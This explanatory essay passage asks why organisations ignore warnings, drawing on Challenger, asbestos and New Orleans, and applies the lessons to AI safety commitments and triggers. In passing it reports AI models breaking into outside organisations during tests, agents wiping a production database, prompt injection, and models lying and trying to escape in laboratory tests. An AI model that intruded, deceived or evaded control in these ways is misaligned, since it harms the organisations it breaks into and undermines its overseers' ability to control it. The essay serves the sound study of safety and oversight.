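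That break-in also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since Hugging Face detected the intruder with its own defences. But two of the organisations that Claude broke into noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Resilience is uneven, and people outside an AI company can't choose how carefully it tests its models. This is a good argument for requiring developers to isolate and monitor their tests, which is a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent, but a much weaker one for restricting who may own a powerful model, because the drawbacks Narayanan and Kapoor describe are large and would begin immediately.

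## Why are warnings ignored, and what makes organisations act on them?

Organisations often ignore credible warnings for reasons that seem sensible at the time: the harm has never happened before, it would fall on somebody else, earlier lapses did no damage, or the evidence is still open to argument. The warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. One remedy is to decide in advance what action to take if a particular warning sign appears, as Anthropic had done before it tightened its safeguards in May 2025. AI companies have since weakened some of these commitments, but a new California law lets the state fine companies that break their own rules.

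### What has never happened before

Richard Clarke, who worked with R.P. Eddy to devise the questions for judging a warner, uses the term "first occurrence syndrome" for people's tendency to dismiss an event because they can't remember anything like it. In a talk reported in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he gave the example of New Orleans. Experts had warned that the city was vulnerable, but it had never flooded as badly as it did after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

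The same assumption can affect how scientists read their instruments. A satellite programme had recorded severe ozone losses before the British team in Antarctica reported the ozone hole in 1985. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that scientists considered the readings suspect and set them aside.

The warnings about New Orleans look more accurate now than they were. Many described a storm that would push water over the levees, but in 2005 design faults caused several floodwalls to collapse before the water reached the top. Still, officials didn't need an exact forecast to see the danger. Hurricane Betsy had flooded part of the city in 1965, and in 2004 a federal exercise had simulated a hurricane flooding much of it.

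Believing every warning of an unprecedented event would be no better. In the same talk, Clarke said that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075, while the UN climate panel's main projections are about a metre or less by 2100. A coastal city that planned for 9 metres might abandon whole districts unnecessarily. The absence of past incidents is some evidence against a risk, but it is weaker evidence if the record is short or conditions have changed. Both are true of AI agents, which have been in wide use for only a few years and get new abilities and permissions every few months.

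### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings, meant to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets, had failed in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

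The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making process before the Challenger disaster, which she had begun studying because it looked like a case of managers knowingly breaking the rules. Earlier flights had come back with damaged O-rings. Each time, engineers looked for the cause and made a repair, and the next safe return seemed to show that it had worked. NASA gradually accepted the risk of damage that the original design did not allow for. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat a departure from its safety standards as normal because nothing terrible has followed.

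The space shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster before Challenger's last flight were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of destruction, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the danger was hard to see from inside NASA. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with O-ring damage might be followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because they came from conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, engineers came to see it as routine and took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Senior officials knew about the damage but relied on the project's engineers to tell them how serious it was.

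This is a good defence of the individuals, but a weaker one of NASA. The discussion on the night before the launch focused on flights with damaged seals, which had happened in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also looked at the flights without damage, and found that all four flights with seals at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. This information was available before the launch, but nobody had put it together.

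NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after foam insulation hit its wing. Foam had damaged shuttles on earlier flights, and engineers had come to consider it tolerable. A few days after the accident, the programme's manager still doubted that foam was the cause and said, "We were comfortable with it."

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay published on Embrace The Red. He argues that companies let agents take important actions despite knowing that a model's output is unreliable. Because this usually goes well, they relax their controls or stop asking a person to approve each action. He notes that agents had already formatted hard drives and wiped a production database. In a post about the essay with the same title, Willison (2025) asked whether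 anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a loss big enough to make headlines.

A record without incidents is even weaker evidence of safety for an AI agent than it was for the shuttle. Attackers can wait until companies trust their agents with something worth stealing, whereas the weather in Florida didn't depend on NASA's confidence. A thousand uneventful runs with no attacker present are therefore little evidence of what will happen during an attack.

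Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, extend the argument to the companies that build the models. They describe four causes of drift:

- pressure to release products quickly
- false confidence from past success
- divisions within a company that keep safety information from the people who could act on it
- the gradual loss of independent oversight

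Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the model's safety certification work on behalf of the US regulator. AI developers similarly write, test and enforce most of their own safety rules.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove AI companies are drifting. Staff resignations and revised safety policies fit their account, but they would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions, and the full evidence of drift exists only after a disaster. OpenAI's decision to let its tests continue after the alert of 27 June 2026 could likewise reflect drift or an ordinary misjudgement of one alert. As a partial test, Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing the dates of policy changes with other events to see whether a company changes its rules in response to new safety information, as it should if it is learning,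 or in response to its competitors, as it should if it is drifting.

### Asbestos and costs that come later

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Under a microscope, the particles had a "sharp glass-like jagged nature". Britain did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998, and the European Union followed in 1999, according to the European Environment Agency.

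One earlier chance to act came in 1906, when a doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who said that nine of his fellow workers had died. The European Environment Agency points out that nobody checked this claim or examined the surviving workers. The inquiry also heard that the disease was less likely to occur in future. People repeated such reassurances for decades, each time blaming the deaths on past working conditions. When a factory reduced its dust, harm from the remaining dust took decades to appear in its workers.

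Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure, and a factory owner seldom pays the full cost. Suppose dust control costs $100,000 for each case it prevents, and each case causes $1 million of harm 40 years later. At 5% interest, that harm is equivalent to about $142,000 today, so prevention is worth the money. But if the owner expects to pay only a tenth of the harm, while workers and public health services bear the rest, spending the $100,000 saves the owner only about $14,000, so an owner who fully understands the danger may still do nothing.

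The European Environment Agency adds that prevention has a clear cost that somebody must pay soon, while the costs of inaction are less visible and spread over more people. Asbestos also had an unfair advantage over safer materials because its price did not include the harm to health.

According to a Dutch estimate, if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have had some 34,000 fewer victims and saved 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion), mainly in building and compensation costs. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *The Precautionary Principle* quotes these figures from the European agency's 2001 report.

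It is fairer to measure the delay from 1965 than from 1898, because Deane knew that the dust was harmful but not that it caused cancer. Researchers established the link with lung cancer in 1955 and with mesothelioma in 1960. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the European agency asked its authors to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times" instead of with modern hindsight. By that standard, it was too much to expect a ban in 1898, but reasonable to expect officials to record how many asbestos workers died, because Deane had suggested which statistics would help and officials knew how to collect them.

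### Waiting for an unmistakable sign

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Only 10% of students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it.

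In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this experiment to explain why people hesitate to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He argues that the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting effort. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so people can leave without embarrassment. Yudkowsky expects that no event will do the same for AGI, because signs that it is close will always be open to argument.

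Experts can also misjudge how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky, who works at the research institute MIRI, chose these examples in hindsight, and he accepts that other people said "50 years" and were right. The examples therefore show that an expert's sense that something is far away is a poor reason to delay, but not that AGI is near. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his warning that people who won't act under uncertainty will wait "until it’s too late to help much, in the best case".

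Other writers argue that a smaller AI disaster, often called a warning shot, will only persuade people to prevent a larger one if they can attribute it to AI. It should also be sudden, because people get used to harm that grows slowly, and unexpected, or nobody will have a reason to change their mind. It helps if people feel the effects themselves. When criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut down its fuel pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. A more sophisticated cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 cut off about 230,000 people, but the power came back within hours and few people outside the country remember it.

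An epidemic started with the help of AI would be sudden, but its origin would be hard to establish. Experts still disagree about how COVID-19 began. *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 essay published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on the most dangerous virus experiments, even though a laboratory accident remained a possible cause. The essay describes the response to earlier warning signs from AI as "a collective shrug". Models had lied and tried to escape, but only some of the time and in artificial laboratory tests, so each sign was easy to dismiss. It predicts that people will already be used to such behaviour by the time a model lies or tries to escape more competently.

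The break-ins of July 2026 got a stronger response. They were sudden, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, call the public reaction "fierce" given how little harm the incidents did. The incidents also surprised these two sceptics, who admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. In September, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described growing alarm inside the industry after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

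These events count against the idea that only a catastrophe will change what companies do. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who had predicted that people would argue about what any sign meant. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers mostly see the incidents as a failure to make models behave as intended, while security specialists mostly blame companies for skipping basic precautions. The incidents also don't show when AGI will arrive, which was Yudkowsky's main subject.

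But OpenAI acted before this argument was settled, so organisations don't always need an unmistakable sign before they act. Governments likewise signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had agreed on what caused the ozone hole. People can agree on a first step more easily when it makes sense under either explanation, as isolating an agent's test environment does.

### Triggers set in advance

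People leave a building when the fire alarm rings partly because they have practised it since school, as one reader commented under Yudkowsky's essay. Another suggested asking AI researchers to say in advance what would alarm them. An organisation can similarly set a trigger in advance, written as an if-then rule.

Alder, the invented payroll company with an email agent, could adopt a rule that if a filter blocks two attempts by the agent to send staff records to an outsider within 30 days, the engineer in charge must remove its access to those records the same day. Alder would then act without waiting for a first theft. The rule also keeps blocked emails from becoming routine, because Alder decides how to treat a second one before anybody has a reason to explain it away. The engineer doesn't have to worry about looking foolish, because the rule requires the action.

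A warning needs a named engineer who is responsible for acting on it. Clarke cites Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. A data scientist had repeatedly warned that hackers could get in, but several people shared responsibility for acting on the warning. No one was clearly responsible for acting on Young and Yung's warning about ransomware either, because it was addressed to the whole security industry.

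The best-known use of a trigger in AI came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's safety policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also had to apply these safeguards if it couldn't rule this out.

In one of Anthropic's tests, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had reached the threshold for stricter safeguards. It therefore activated them, even though it had not concluded that the model had definitely reached the threshold and nobody was known to have used its models to build such a weapon. It made the model's files harder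 to steal and added filters to detect dangerous biological and chemical work in conversations. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not need these measures.

The policy's wording mattered a great deal, because a rule that required proof of danger would have allowed Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with its old safeguards while it did more tests. Barkett and colleagues describe the same difference at NASA, where engineers originally had to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 those who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

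The precaution's drawbacks were also moderate. A similar filter that Anthropic tested earlier in 2025 increased computing costs by about 24% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Nobody knows whether the safeguards prevented an attack.

### Vague thresholds and rewritten rules

One of critics' two main complaints about such commitments is that the thresholds are vague. Anthropic's policy did not define exactly how much help with a weapon would be "significant", so a score 2.5 times as high in a planning exercise could support either decision. In 2025 the company chose the cautious one. A company under more pressure could read the same result differently, and in most cases it would be judging its own model.

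The second complaint is that companies can change rules that become inconvenient. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against certain employees with access to the systems that handle a model's files.

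Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that pausing would not help if less careful developers carried on. It promised regular public reports on risk instead, and kept a weaker commitment to delay in some circumstances. Kapoor and Narayanan note that seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier" because safety work was falling behind.

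By Barkett and colleagues' test, OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's February 2026 change look like drift, because both responded to competition. OpenAI's stricter monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in looks like learning, as does its second pause in training. Parekh reports that the pause came while OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly.

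A trigger also fails if the people under pressure can waive it. In July 1985, NASA placed a formal restriction on launches because of damage to the O-rings, but waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. After the disaster, the presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. Vaughan reports that NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. When Columbia was lost, the programmes still funded the local safety teams that were supposed to check them.

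Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies have safety teams that can stop a release and can't be overruled by managers under pressure to ship. They also want independent investigators, like those who examine air crashes, and an anonymous system for reporting near misses. These changes would help with vague thresholds too, because someone without a stake in the release would decide whether a model had crossed one.

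California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, provides some outside enforcement. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers can still weaken their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, and the maximum fine is small compared with what a company could lose by delaying a major model. Kapoor and Narayanan propose making AI companies liable for what their agents do. That would more directly address the problem that delayed action on asbestos, because a company that had to pay for a break-in by its agent would have a financial reason to prevent it.
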